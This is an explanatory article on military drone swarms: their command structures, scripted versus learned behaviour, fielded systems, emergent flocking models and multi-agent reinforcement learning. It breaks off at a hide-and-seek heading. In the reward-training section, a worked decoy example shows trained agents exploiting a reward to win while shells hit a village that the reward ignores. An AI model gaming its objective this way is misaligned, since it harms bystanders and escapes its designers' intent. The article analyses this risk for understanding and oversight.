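# Learned behaviour in military swarms: why it can be hard to predict, oversee and explain

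## What a military swarm is, and how much of its behaviour is learned

A military swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually small drones, that coordinate with one another towards a common goal and that a person steers as a group rather than individually. Armed forces want swarms to search large areas, overwhelm air defences, guard perimeters and deceive an enemy about where an attack will come from. The idea borrows from ant colonies and bird flocks, in which animals with fairly simple habits produce complex group behaviour. Unlike these animal groups, robot swarms are designed and deployed by people, who are therefore accountable for what the swarms do.

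How well people can predict a swarm's actions depends a good deal on whether its behaviour is programmed or learned. Programmers can specify the behaviour in advance, or they can let a computer find it by trial and error, usually in simulation. A swarm with learned behaviour may use tactics that no designer specified.

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for a European network of disarmament think tanks, distinguishes swarms from other groups of drones by their internal coordination. If thirty drones hit an airfield at the same moment but follow separate routes and exchange no information, she calls them a proto-swarm. If an operator controls each vehicle separately, she calls the group a multi-robot system. The drone light shows that often illustrate articles on swarms don't meet her definition either, because they use pre-programmed routes and central control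 (TechRadar, *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge*). A swarm can mix different kinds of vehicles, and some can be crewed, so one piloted aircraft with a dozen drones around it can qualify. A swarm can also be unarmed, but an unarmed reconnaissance swarm can still supply the information that leads to a strike, or stray across a border and look like an attack.

People give orders to the swarm as a whole, partly out of necessity, and algorithms handle spacing, flight paths and the division of tasks. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) call direct control of each robot both impossible and counterproductive.

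In machine learning terms, an agent is one decision-making member of the group, here usually one vehicle and its software. At each moment it has an observation, which may include a camera image, its own position and the latest messages from its neighbours. Its policy is the rule that turns the observation into an action. The policy is written π(a | o), the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes o. A policy can be twenty lines of hand-written code or a neural network, which is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

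Designers set those weights by choosing a formula, called the reward, that scores each step of a practice mission. Training then adjusts the weights to make the expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T over a mission of T steps, as large as possible. When several agents train together, engineers call this multi-agent reinforcement learning. A swarm whose programmers wrote every rule by hand has policies but no reward. A swarm that has finished training no longer needs the reward, because its drones fly using only the weights.

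### Four ways to organise a swarm

Verbruggen distinguishes four command structures, two of which have a central planner. Each offers some military advantage in exchange for some loss of control.

Under centralised control, one leader commands every vehicle, which gives the operator fairly complete control while the leader is working. Such a swarm finds good-enough plans quickly, and its behaviour is easier to plan in advance than that of a decentralised swarm. But the leader has a heavy computing load, its commands take time to spread, and an enemy who destroys or jams it may disable the whole group and end the operator's control all at once.

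In hierarchical coordination, an order goes to several squad leaders, which divide the work among their members. This should make planning easier, since each leader handles a smaller problem, and the loss of one leader need not stop the other squads. But reports on the state of the swarm have to pass back up through the hierarchy, and Verbruggen singles out hierarchical set-ups for the delay this causes. A commander may therefore see the swarm as it was some time ago.

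In coordination by consensus, the vehicles have no leader and decide who does what by voting or by auction. In a simple auction for a task such as looking behind a ridge, each drone calculates a bid from the distance and battery the trip would require, all the drones broadcast their bids, and the lowest bidder goes. If that drone then stops communicating, the others can run the auction again, so losing any one drone does not end the task. However, according to Verbruggen, people cannot readily perceive the many local exchanges that produce a consensus, so they struggle to judge how far the swarm has got.

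In emergent coordination, each vehicle responds to the vehicles around it, for instance by keeping a certain distance from them, and the group's pattern arises from those responses without a vote. This takes little bandwidth, a commander can add vehicles easily, and cheap machines with simple programs can achieve complicated results. But each vehicle acts on local information, and no message or memory in the group contains the overall plan, so an operator has no plan to amend. Verbruggen considers this design's control problems the most pressing, and cites researchers who doubt that a person could reliably abort a mission once such a swarm began to act dangerously.

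Battlefields have poor communications, and an enemy will try to make them worse. This favours decentralised designs, which are also less predictable. Low price also favours them, because cheap drones have weaker sensors, radios and processors. This ranking is somewhat uncertain, because Verbruggen drew it from the swarm-robotics literature, most of which reported simulations and laboratory trials under favourable conditions, and she expected operational military swarms to be a few decades off.

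Many roboticists would not call the two centralised designs swarms. Verbruggen includes them because policy discussions do, and military announcements use the word at least as freely.

A swarm with any of the four structures may or may not include learned behaviour. For example, an emergent swarm can run on three hand-written rules, while the central planner of a tightly controlled swarm can be a neural network whose workings no programmer could put into words.

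### Scripts, frozen policies and policies that keep learning

Suppose ten drones have to search a valley for a parked truck. The valley is five kilometres long and two wide, and each drone's camera covers a strip 100 metres across. (The example and its figures are invented.)

In the simplest scripted version, a programmer divides the valley into ten lanes, each 200 metres wide. Each drone flies up one half of its lane and back down the other, a ten-kilometre trip that takes about 17 minutes at ten metres a second. If a drone stops transmitting, its neighbour flies the missing lane after finishing its own. Ignoring wind, the programmer can predict before launch that at minute nine every drone will just have turned round at the far end, and that losing one drone will roughly double the search time.

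A looser script makes the swarm less predictable. Suppose each drone must fly to the nearest patch of ground that no other drone has claimed. The programmer still knows every rule and can explain it, but the routes now depend on gusts of wind and the order in which radio messages arrive. Engineers also often find rules that work by trial and error. Verbruggen describes them making small changes to an algorithm over many experiments until the swarm does what they want. With hand-written rules, though, people run the search themselves and can read the rules they end up with.

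Operators usually receive scripts as a playbook, a set of predefined tactics to choose from. When Verbruggen wrote, the US Naval Postgraduate School was developing such playbooks, and DARPA's OFFSET programme took a similar approach to swarm tactics. She expected playbooks to become the most common way of controlling swarms on the battlefield, but cautioned that they contain their designers' intentions, which may differ from the operator's. If the truck in the valley starts to move and every available play assumes it is parked, the operator can only choose the least unsuitable play.

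Suppose instead that the designers write no lanes and no rule about patches. They write a reward that gives one point for each patch of ground that a drone sees for the first time, a hundred for finding the truck, and minus fifty for a collision. They build a simulator that generates valleys, and ten copies of a neural network fly a few hundred thousand searches in it while the training program adjusts the weights. When training ends, the designers copy the weights onto the drones and don't change them again, so the drones fly with what is called a frozen policy.

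At that point the designers know the reward formula, the range of valleys in the simulator and the success rate in trials. They can also print out every weight in the policy, but they don't have a description of the tactic it produces. By watching replays, they might discover that eight drones sweep the slopes while two loiter above the road, perhaps because most of the simulated trucks stood near roads. The swarm learned this tactic without anyone specifying it, so the designers have to find out about it much as an outsider would.

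Given the same observations, a frozen policy produces the same actions in March as in January, or at least the same probabilities of action. A test result therefore stays informative as long as the valleys where the swarm is used resemble the ones in the test. A difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use is called distribution shift. A roadless valley with the truck under trees would be an example.

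In the remaining case, the weights keep changing after launch. The designers know the policy the drones started with and the procedure that updates it. But the tests covered only the first day's weights, so by the fourth day of use the drones are flying on weights that nobody has tested. If each drone learns from its own flights, there are soon ten different policies, and to predict what any one drone will do, an engineer would need a record of everything that has happened to it. Freezing the weights again and retesting them would restore some knowledge of how the drones will behave, but the drones would stop learning.

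Learning in use is also difficult because it needs some signal of success, and a swarm over a real valley gets hardly any. The simulator has a record of where the truck is, so it can score a miss. Over a real valley, the drones get no signal about a truck they failed to see. Learning by trial and error also involves making mistakes, which in real use can mean losing vehicles or worse. These difficulties may partly explain why there is so little public evidence of swarms that learn in use, though military secrecy would have the same effect.

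Two kinds of change in a swarm's behaviour can be mistaken for learning in use. First, a frozen policy can respond to events. When a drone disappears, its neighbours may spread out to cover the gap, and a network with some memory can act on what it saw ten minutes ago, but the policy itself stays the same. A claim that a swarm "adapts in real time" is therefore compatible with all three sources of behaviour, including a script. Second, the policy can be retrained between missions. A company can collect last week's flight recordings, train a new version on them and load it before the next sortie. Each version is frozen during flight and can be tested beforehand.

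A single drone can also combine learned and hand-written behaviour. It may use a trained network to recognise trucks in camera images but follow a few hand-written rules to coordinate with the other drones. Knowing that a drone "uses AI" is therefore very little help in judging the swarm.

### Predictability and understandability

Predictability and understandability are separate properties, and whether a behaviour is scripted or learned does not by itself determine either one. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of military AI, starts from the requirement that a system should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. Predictability is how well people can say beforehand what the system will do in given conditions, and understandability is how well they can grasp the reasons for what it does.

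The truck-recogniser on the valley drones could easily be predictable without being explainable. Suppose it correctly labelled 99% of ten thousand test images from similar valleys, with about the same accuracy in each batch. An operator would then know quite well what to expect from it. But if the operator asked why it took a particular grey shape for a truck, the engineers might have little to offer beyond the model's weights.

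The loose search script is the reverse case. Its one rule is easy to understand, and a drone makes any given move simply because that patch was the nearest free one. But Verbruggen reports that adding a random element is a common way to stop all the vehicles doing the same thing at once. With even a small one, nobody can say before launch which drone will be over the bridge at minute nine.

How predictable a swarm is depends on what someone wants to predict. The designers of the loose script might be confident that the swarm will cover the whole valley within 25 minutes in nearly every run, yet have no idea which route each drone will take. That may be enough for a search, but it probably isn't if the drones carry weapons and there is a village by the bridge.

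The two properties are also less independent than the examples suggest. The recogniser's record supports predictions about valleys like those in the test images. It is hard to judge whether the record also supports predictions about snow without some understanding of what the network responds to. So a trained policy can be more predictable than a script within the conditions of its tests, but there may be little indication of where those conditions end.

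### What armed forces have fielded and tested

These distinctions are hard to apply to the public record, because governments and companies describe what their swarms can do but seldom say where the behaviour came from.

Perdix is the best-known early case. In October 2016, three US Navy F/A-18 fighters released 103 of these micro-drones over China Lake in California, in a test by the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office and Naval Air Systems Command. The Department of Defense said the drones showed collective decision-making and other advanced swarm behaviours. Naval Today's *US Navy F/A-18s release drone swarms in technology demonstration* quotes the office's director, William Roper, who said that the drones were "not pre-programmed synchronized individuals" and shared one distributed brain. Roper was contrasting them with drones that follow a choreography. His description would fit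 hand-written rules for responding to neighbours just as well as learned behaviour, although people have sometimes taken it to mean that Perdix learned. Whether training played any part in the coordination has not been disclosed.

Four years later, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli still found no operational swarms and called the technology brittle. The projects they surveyed had managed narrow tasks such as flying in formation, mapping an area or patrolling a boundary.

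The war in Ukraine advanced military swarming faster than was forecast in 2019 and 2020. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the local company Swarmer in combat more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. People choose the target, and the drones coordinate the timing of the attack among themselves. This is coordination in Verbruggen's sense, though on a very small scale. How much of it is scripted and how much is learned has not been disclosed.

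In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described the components of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. The V2U carries a small computer with an Nvidia module for running neural networks, and the service said the drone can search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainian observers have also described V2Us flying in groups, with wings in different colours that might let their cameras tell one drone from another. If these accounts are right, the V2U's target recognition is learned, almost certainly by training before flight. How the drones coordinate is undisclosed, and it may not be learned, since a short script could make a drone follow a coloured wing. All of this information comes from one side in the war, working from wreckage and observation.

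The largest public effort in the United States concerns the link between the operator and the vehicles. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, opened a prize challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, worth up to $100 million. DIU (2026) asked for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch input into instructions for a mixed fleet. Vendors go through sprints of increasing difficulty, and those that fail one drop out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the warfare group, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Operators would no longer have to pick plays from a playbook themselves, but the software could still translate a spoken order into a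 choice from the same list of scripted plays.

The challenge has since become a programme, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, said on 19 November that it had advanced the effort and would release the results once the challenge was complete. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live to see whether each one reduced the operator's workload and could incorporate different kinds of vehicle. How the vehicles are coordinated is again undisclosed. An orchestrator that assigns tasks to a fleet looks like one of Verbruggen's centralised designs, which would make it one of the more predictable ones, and some roboticists would not call it a swarm.

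Donovan also asked that the human always have a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. Understanding why is the harder part if a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, translates orders for the fleet. Engineers now routinely use such models to turn free-form speech into machine instructions. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that some defence officials want to limit generative models to this translation and keep them away from the drones' behaviour. Software that engineers can test separately would then control the flying. But a learned component would still interpret the orders, and if it misread one, the error would reach every vehicle.

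Scout AI, an American start-up, has gone past that restriction. Its Fury Orchestrator checks a mission plan, assigns each vehicle a role, follows progress and changes tasks as needed, according to NextGen Defense, whose account rests largely on the company's own claims. In a demonstration that Wired described in February 2026, a large model passed commands to smaller ones aboard a ground vehicle and two drones, and the group found and blew up a truck. The coordination is at least partly learned, because a trained model divides the work. The learning differs from that in the valley search, however, because language models get most of their abilities from text. Scout AI has not disclosed whether it also trained its models together on reward for joint missions. The demonstration was a single staged strike with three vehicles, so it is only slight evidence of how the system would behave with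 a much larger group.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up Swarm Forge as a way for elite combat units and technology companies to discover, test and scale new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems. It is not itself a swarm. As the strategy describes it, people discover the new ways of fighting, and the strategy leaves open whether the swarms they work with run on scripts or trained policies.

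No public record shows a fielded swarm learning new tactics in combat. TechRadar judged in February 2026 that swarming of any kind was not yet a dependable battlefield capability, which makes this absence less surprising. A policy that was trained and then frozen is much easier to hide, or to leave out of a press release, than learning in combat. A swarm using such a policy could already be in service without public descriptions revealing it.

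## How simple rules for each vehicle produce group behaviour that nobody wrote

A swarm can surprise its designers even if its vehicles do not learn. When every vehicle follows a few hand-written rules about its neighbours, the group may form patterns that are not in any of those rules. Engineers call such patterns emergent behaviour.

### Three rules for a flock

The best-known example comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without plotting each bird's path by hand, which would have been tedious and hard to get right. He programmed one simulated bird, which he called a boid, made many copies and let them react to one another. Each boid follows three rules, in this order of priority:

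1. Avoid collisions with nearby boids.
2. Match the speed and heading of nearby boids.
3. Stay close to nearby boids.

Each rule produces a request to accelerate in some direction. Reynolds first averaged the requests, which worked fairly well in open air. Near an obstacle, though, requests to swerve left and right could cancel out, and the boid would fly straight into it. He then limited each boid's total acceleration and gave the most urgent rule first use of it.

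A boid responds only to neighbours within a certain radius, and more strongly to the closer ones. In an earlier version, every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and widely scattered boids all converged on the middle at once. When boids respond only to neighbours, they form flocks that turn together, merge with other flocks and split to pass an obstacle. There is no rule for splitting. A flock can split because a boid that stays with its immediate neighbours is still following the third rule, even if the rest of the flock has gone the other way.

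Apart from the random starting positions, the simulation was deterministic, so Reynolds could replay any run exactly. He still didn't know how a new run would go until he watched it. He enjoyed the surprises less as deadlines approached, and reported spending a lot of time trying to make flocks move as intended. A drone swarm with the same rules might split into two groups around a hill when its operator had planned for one.

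### A threshold between disorder and common motion

In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, reduced flocking to a single rule. Their simulated particles are points that move across a square at the same constant speed. At each time step, every point takes the average heading of all the points within a radius r, itself included, and adds a random error:

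θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

Here θ is the heading, the angle brackets stand for the average within the radius, and the computer picks Δθ uniformly at random from −η/2 to +η/2. η sets the amount of noise. At η = 0 each point takes exactly the average heading, and at η = 2π the points move in random directions.

To measure how far the group moves as one, the physicists added up all the velocities as arrows and divided the length of the result by the number of points N times their speed v:

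vₐ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (Nv)

The result is close to 0 when the headings cancel out and close to 1 when all the points move the same way. In runs with 300 points, low density and low noise produced small groups travelling in different directions. At high density and low noise, all the points ended up moving in one direction, although the rule doesn't favour any direction.

Vicsek and colleagues put the threshold between disorder and common motion at a noise of about 2.9 for a density of 0.4 points per square of side r. That noise allows each point an error of up to 83 degrees to either side. Just below the threshold, order (vₐ) grew roughly as the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.45. Order therefore grows fastest at first, and reducing noise to 1% below the threshold produces about a third as much order as reducing it to 10% below. Raising the density at constant noise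 has a similar effect.

In a drone swarm, jammed navigation or gusty wind could act as noise, and density would fall as drones spread out or the enemy shot some down. These conditions might therefore make a swarm stop moving together and become disordered, even though every drone still followed its rule correctly. The value 2.9 doesn't apply to drones, because they have mass, take time to turn and usually follow more than one rule.

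Physicists disagree about how sudden the change is, even after almost thirty years of work on a one-line rule. Grégoire and Chaté, in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion*, ran larger simulations and found an abrupt jump in every variant they tried. They attributed the smooth curve of 1995 to the small size of the simulated groups. They also found hysteresis, which means that near the threshold the group's state depends on its history, so restoring the old noise level may not restore the old order. But *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reports a smooth transition in systems of up to 131,044 particles. *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) treats the abrupt version as established, while Yan (2024), in *Mechanism of the Nonequilibrium Phase Transition in Self-Propelled Particles with Alignment*, still considers the nature of the transition a challenge.

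The effect of group size is probably more relevant to engineers than the dispute. Grégoire and Chaté also simulated points that attract one another and so stay together. As they strengthened the tendency to align, a group of 4,096 points began moving smoothly and stayed together, but a group of 16,384 broke into subgroups near the threshold. Testing only the smaller group would not have revealed the break-up.

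### Why checking every vehicle does not check the group

Suppose each vehicle in a swarm has six modes: search, follow, relay messages, wait, evade and return. An engineer who tests one vehicle has six modes to check. But ten vehicles can be in 6¹⁰ combinations of modes, about 60 million, and twenty can be in 6²⁰, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. At a thousand checks a second, checking every combination would take 17 hours for ten vehicles and about 116,000 years for twenty.

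This count is too high if the vehicles are identical and only the number in each mode matters. Twenty vehicles then have just 53,130 combinations, which a computer could check in a minute. But it usually matters which vehicle is in which mode. A drone relaying messages may connect two halves of the swarm if it is in the middle, but connect nothing if it is at the edge. The count also leaves out position, speed, battery charge and the order in which the modes changed, all of which can affect what happens next. Engineers can test a sample of the combinations, and a mathematical proof can sometimes cover a great many without listing them.

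A vehicle tested alone has no neighbours, so the test never exercises the rules that produce the group's behaviour. *Particle robotics based on statistical mechanics of loosely coupled components* (Li, Batra and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case, in which the robots are discs, about 15 centimetres across when contracted, that can only expand and contract. A single disc stays where it is, and two discs held together by magnets just pulse. But when each disc in a cluster times its pulses by the brightness of the light it senses, waves of expansion run through the cluster and the cluster crawls towards the light. Testing each disc separately would not reveal that the cluster can travel.

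Testing a vehicle with simulated neighbours is better than testing it alone. But real neighbours react to the vehicle, and their reactions change what it senses next. Recorded neighbours can't react, so engineers would have to simulate the swarm itself to reproduce this feedback properly.

### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau gave this kind of surprise a precise definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He called a property of a whole system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step and seeing what results. The external conditions include the starting arrangement and everything that later affects the system from outside.

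His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier, and a live cell survives only if two or three were. Some patterns can be predicted far ahead without simulation. A five-cell pattern called the glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so simple arithmetic gives its position a million steps ahead if nothing gets in its way. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions, and the only known way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

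Emergent behaviour, in Bedau's sense, still results from what the parts do. Someone who knew a swarm's rules and all the external conditions could predict its behaviour exactly by simulating it. For a swarm in the open air, those conditions include every future gust, lost message and enemy action. Bedau accepts that systems of this kind are predictable only "in principle". An engineer can simulate thousands of possible flights and count how often each outcome occurs, but can't tell which flight will actually happen.

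*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that some critics think "only by simulation" describes the limits of human knowledge, not the system. Bedau holds that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, and that even an immensely fast calculator would have to go through the steps. He also admits that there is generally no proof that a shortcut is impossible. His claim about the R pentomino rests on experience with the game, and most claims that a particular swarm's behaviour is emergent would also rest on experience.

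A shortcut that nobody has discovered does not help someone planning a mission. But nobody has proved that shortcuts are impossible, so engineers may still find them, and for some properties of swarms they already have.

### Forecasting the average

Engineers often design for emergent behaviour. Reynolds got his flocks to follow a script by giving all the boids a common target and moving it ahead of them. He did not plan the individual paths, but the flock went roughly where he wanted.

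The more mathematical methods treat a swarm somewhat as physicists treat a gas, whose pressure they can calculate without tracking individual molecules. A mean-field model replaces the individual robots with a density, the expected share of the swarm at each place and time. As *Robust optimal density control of robotic swarms* (2022) explains, designers can specify the density they want, for example to cover or map an area, and derive each robot's rule from it. The robots then reproduce that density on average over many runs. Solving a mean-field model can also take much less computing than simulating the robots individually, and in *Interacting particles with Lévy strategies* (2018) it was more than a hundred times faster.

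Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, apply this approach to missions with several phases. For the robots in each phase, the density ρ changes according to

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(uρ) + ∇·(D∇ρ) + R(ρ)

The first term on the right describes how robots move in a chosen direction u, the second how they spread from crowded to emptier places at a rate set by D, and the third how they switch between phases, for instance from searching to returning. A trained neural network adjusts these three processes within bounds, but the equation still gives engineers a readable description of what the group is doing. The team tested the method on foraging, navigation in formation, and search and rescue, both in simulation and with small E-puck robots, and describes these missions as proofs of concept.

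In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of such equations with 24 experiments using 50 simple robots on a floor of red and blue tiles. The robots had to agree on the better colour. Each robot estimated the quality of the colour it favoured, and the higher the estimate, the longer it broadcast its opinion. In some runs, a robot copied a random neighbour's opinion. In others, a robot that heard a conflicting opinion first became undecided and only then adopted a neighbour's opinion, a rule modelled on house-hunting honeybees. The final shares of robots favouring each colour closely followed the trends the equations had predicted, with small deviations that probably came from robots getting stuck near the walls.

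This is good evidence that a group average can be predictable when individual paths aren't. But under many conditions the honeybee rule's equations have two stable outcomes, agreement on the better colour and agreement on the worse one, and early chance fluctuations can tip the swarm towards either. The equations correctly describe the possible outcomes but don't predict which one a given run will reach. In simulations, swarms of 200 chose the worse colour less often than swarms of 50, because chance fluctuations have less effect in a larger group. The remaining errors would matter to an operator whose swarm was choosing between two buildings.

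Mean-field forecasts depend on having many robots. *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* assumes that fluctuations are small enough for most runs to resemble the average, and warns that the method doesn't provide details of individual robots. If 10,000 robots are each independently as likely to be in the north half of an area as the south, the share in the north will typically differ from 50% by half a percentage point. With three robots, the typical difference is 29 points. The Ukrainian attacks with Swarmer's software typically used three drones, so an average would be of little use in predicting any single attack.

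The forecasts can also be wrong for larger groups. *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) compared a mean-field model's predictions with simulations of robots foraging in four kinds of layout. The predictions generally matched the results well, but in one kind of layout they sometimes fell outside the 95% confidence interval, though they still followed the overall trend.

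### Can unpredictable drones make a reliable swarm?

Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, argues that emergent behaviour can make individual drones less predictable and the swarm more reliable. His argument appears in the *Responsible AI Symposium*, a series from the Lieber Institute, a West Point centre on the law of war. His example is the Hunter 2-S, a set of coordinating drones made by Halcon. He reasons that if nobody can tell what each drone will do, the enemy has more trouble defending against them, and the swarm is more likely to achieve its objective. He concludes that critics and supporters of swarms can both be right, depending on whether they assess the individual drones or the whole swarm.

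Trusilo offers no measurements, but work on disc robots by Li and colleagues provides some support. In simulations with 20% of the discs dead, clusters still moved at 48% to 60% of their normal speed. Speed also varied less from run to run as clusters grew, until it became predictable. However, the researchers expected exact shapes to be difficult to form, because nobody controls where each disc goes. In simulations with a thousand discs or more, groups also broke away, and some continued at a different speed. A cluster's average speed can therefore be very predictable even when part of the cluster has broken away.

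As with the loose search script, whether Trusilo's argument works depends on what someone wants to predict. It works well for area covered. The earlier valley, five kilometres by two, can be divided into 1,000 square patches. If the drones wander so erratically that each of 3,000 visits falls on a random patch, they will miss about 50 patches on average, and in nearly every run they will cover between 93% and 97% of the valley. But nobody can predict which patches they will miss.

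The argument fails for predicting where a particular weapon will land. Suppose 100 armed drones each have an independent 1% chance of striking outside the target area. At least 95 will strike inside it in more than 999 attacks out of 1,000, so the swarm destroys the target very reliably. Yet the chance that at least one weapon lands outside is 63%, compared with about 10% for a swarm of ten. Adding drones makes the total effect more certain, but it also makes a stray strike more likely, and accurate strikes don't undo the harm a stray one causes.

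Both calculations assume that the drones err independently. But drones that run the same software and react to one another can make the same mistake at the same time. Extra drones then provide much less protection against failure, and the swarm may cover far less area than forecast.

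## How training by reward produces tactics the designers did not specify

When people write the rules for a swarm, only the group's pattern can surprise them. If the swarm learns instead, its designers choose what to reward and a training program searches for behaviour that earns it, so the rules can surprise them too.

### What the designers write down

Engineers usually describe the training task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DRG-MAPPO*, a study of simulated air combat from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, use a standard version. Each agent i has an observation oᵢ, an action aᵢ and a reward Rᵢ, and the process adds three further parts:

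- a state s, which is everything the simulator tracks at one moment, including where the truck is in the valley search
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action a, which is all the agents' actions together
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The reward Rᵢ(s, a) depends on the state and the joint action, and it may be the same for the whole team.

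The process is decentralised because each drone picks its own action, and partially observable because no drone sees the whole state. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the drones' current actions.

For each agent, training maximises the expected total reward, now with later rewards discounted:

E_π [ Rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γRᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … + γᵀRᵢ(s_T, a_T) ]

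E_π stands for the average over many missions flown with the policies π. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

This formula does not specify tactics, so two policies with the same expected total reward count as equally good, no matter how differently the drones fly.

### One round of training

Many recent systems, including the one by Liu and colleagues, use multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), which trains two networks. The actor is the policy and receives only what a drone would observe. The critic predicts future reward, and during training it can use the full state, including the truck's position. The drones don't need the critic once training ends, so they can fly on local information alone. Engineers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

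One round goes roughly like this:

1. The drones fly a batch of simulated missions with the current policy, and the program records every observation, action and reward.
2. For each action, the program estimates the advantage, which is how much better things went than the critic had forecast. In its simplest form this is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received, V is the critic's forecast, and s and s′ are the states before and after the action. Most systems also add the differences from later steps, with decreasing weight.
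3. The program adjusts the actor's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.
4. It corrects the critic's forecasts using the rewards that actually came in, and the next round begins.

Big jumps in the policy can wreck training, so the third step has a brake. The program maximises the average of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ), where ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

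Â is the estimated advantage, and "clip" keeps the ratio ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose a drone turned towards the ridge with a probability of 10%, and ε is 0.2. If the turn went better than forecast, raising the probability above 12% in that round brings no further gain, and if it went worse, neither does lowering it below 8%. Rising by a fifth each round, the probability would take about a dozen rounds to get from 10% to 90%.

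Each training update changes the probability of individual actions. If high total rewards repeatedly follow a sequence of actions by several drones, every action in that sequence becomes more likely, and the drones end up with a joint tactic that the program never represented as a tactic.

### Training against past opponents

A swarm that trains against a simulated enemy following a single script may learn only how to beat that script. In self-play, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the agents in training, so they get harder to beat as the agents improve. When one side finds a new tactic, the other has to learn to counter it, without the designers having specified either the tactic or the problem it creates.

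Training only against the newest opponent can make both sides cycle through the same tactics. For example, attackers learn to come from the left, defenders move left, attackers switch to the right, defenders follow, and the attackers learn to come from the left again. Engineers therefore often keep a pool of past opponents and require each new policy to do well against all of them.

In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained simulated fighter jets in four stages. The opponent first flew to random points, then chased the agent and fired at it, then used the agent's own policy. In the last stage, which they call league play, each opponent used a policy picked at random from those produced in the third stage. An F-16 attack policy from the last stage won 64% of its duels against its third-stage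 version and lost 15%.

In *UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026), both sides have a growing pool of policies. The program plays every policy of the Blue swarm against every policy of its Red enemy and records the average scores in a table. It uses the table to calculate the mixture of policies that gives each side the best guaranteed result. (In matching pennies, this is heads half the time and tails half the time.) It then trains a new Blue policy against opponents drawn from Red's mixture and a new Red policy against opponents drawn from Blue's, adds both to the pools and starts again.

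### A decoy that no line of the reward mentions

Suppose four drones are looking for targets near an air-defence gun, and the team shares a reward of 10 for each target found and minus 2 for each drone lost. If the drones search carefully and stay out of range, they find one target and lose no drones, for a total of 10. If one drone flies at the gun, draws its fire and is lost, the other three can slip past and find three targets, for a total of 3 × 10 − 2 = 28.

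Early in training the drones move almost at random, and in some mission one strays towards the gun while the others happen to be well placed. If the critic had forecast a reward of 10, that mission earned 18 more than expected. The update makes the actions in that mission more likely, including the flight towards the gun. After enough rounds, one drone heads for the gun in nearly every mission. A designer watching the replays would call that drone a decoy, but the reward depends only on targets and lost drones.

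The tactic doesn't have to work often. Suppose that when it fails, the team still finds one target but loses the decoy, for a total of 8. Sending a decoy then scores higher on average than careful search as long as it works more than one time in ten.

At a penalty of 20 for each lost drone, the decoy plan earns 30 − 20 = 10 and the two plans tie. Below 20 the decoy plan is better, and above 20 careful search is. A designer choosing between penalties of 15 and 25 is therefore also choosing whether the swarm uses decoys, but may think the choice is only about what a drone is worth. The decoy plan also depends on the drones sharing the reward. If each drone earned points only for its own finds and lost points only for its own loss, the decoy would get minus 2, and training would discourage it from approaching the gun.

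Suppose that shells fired at the decoy land on a village. The reward has no term for harm to people below, so the plan still scores 28. If a route over the village let the drones find targets slightly faster, training would favour that route. The designers could add a large penalty for each casualty, but it would affect training only if the simulator included villagers and calculated where the shells fell.

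### Three kinds of learned tactic

Two useful questions about a learned tactic are whether it earns a high reward and whether the designers would approve of it once they saw it.

Some unforeseen tactics are welcome because they earn a high reward and also serve the designers' purpose. Others exploit an omission or error in the reward or the simulator to earn a high reward without serving that purpose. Some learned behaviour simply fails to earn much reward, often because training ended too early or got stuck.

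A graph of the reward during training will usually show a plain failure, but nobody can use it to tell a wanted tactic from an exploit, because both score well. Someone has to watch what the agents do and know what to look for. Whether a tactic is wanted can also depend on where the drones use it. A commander with plenty of cheap drones might be delighted with the decoy over an empty hillside but appalled by it over the village.

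### Hide-and-seek (2019)

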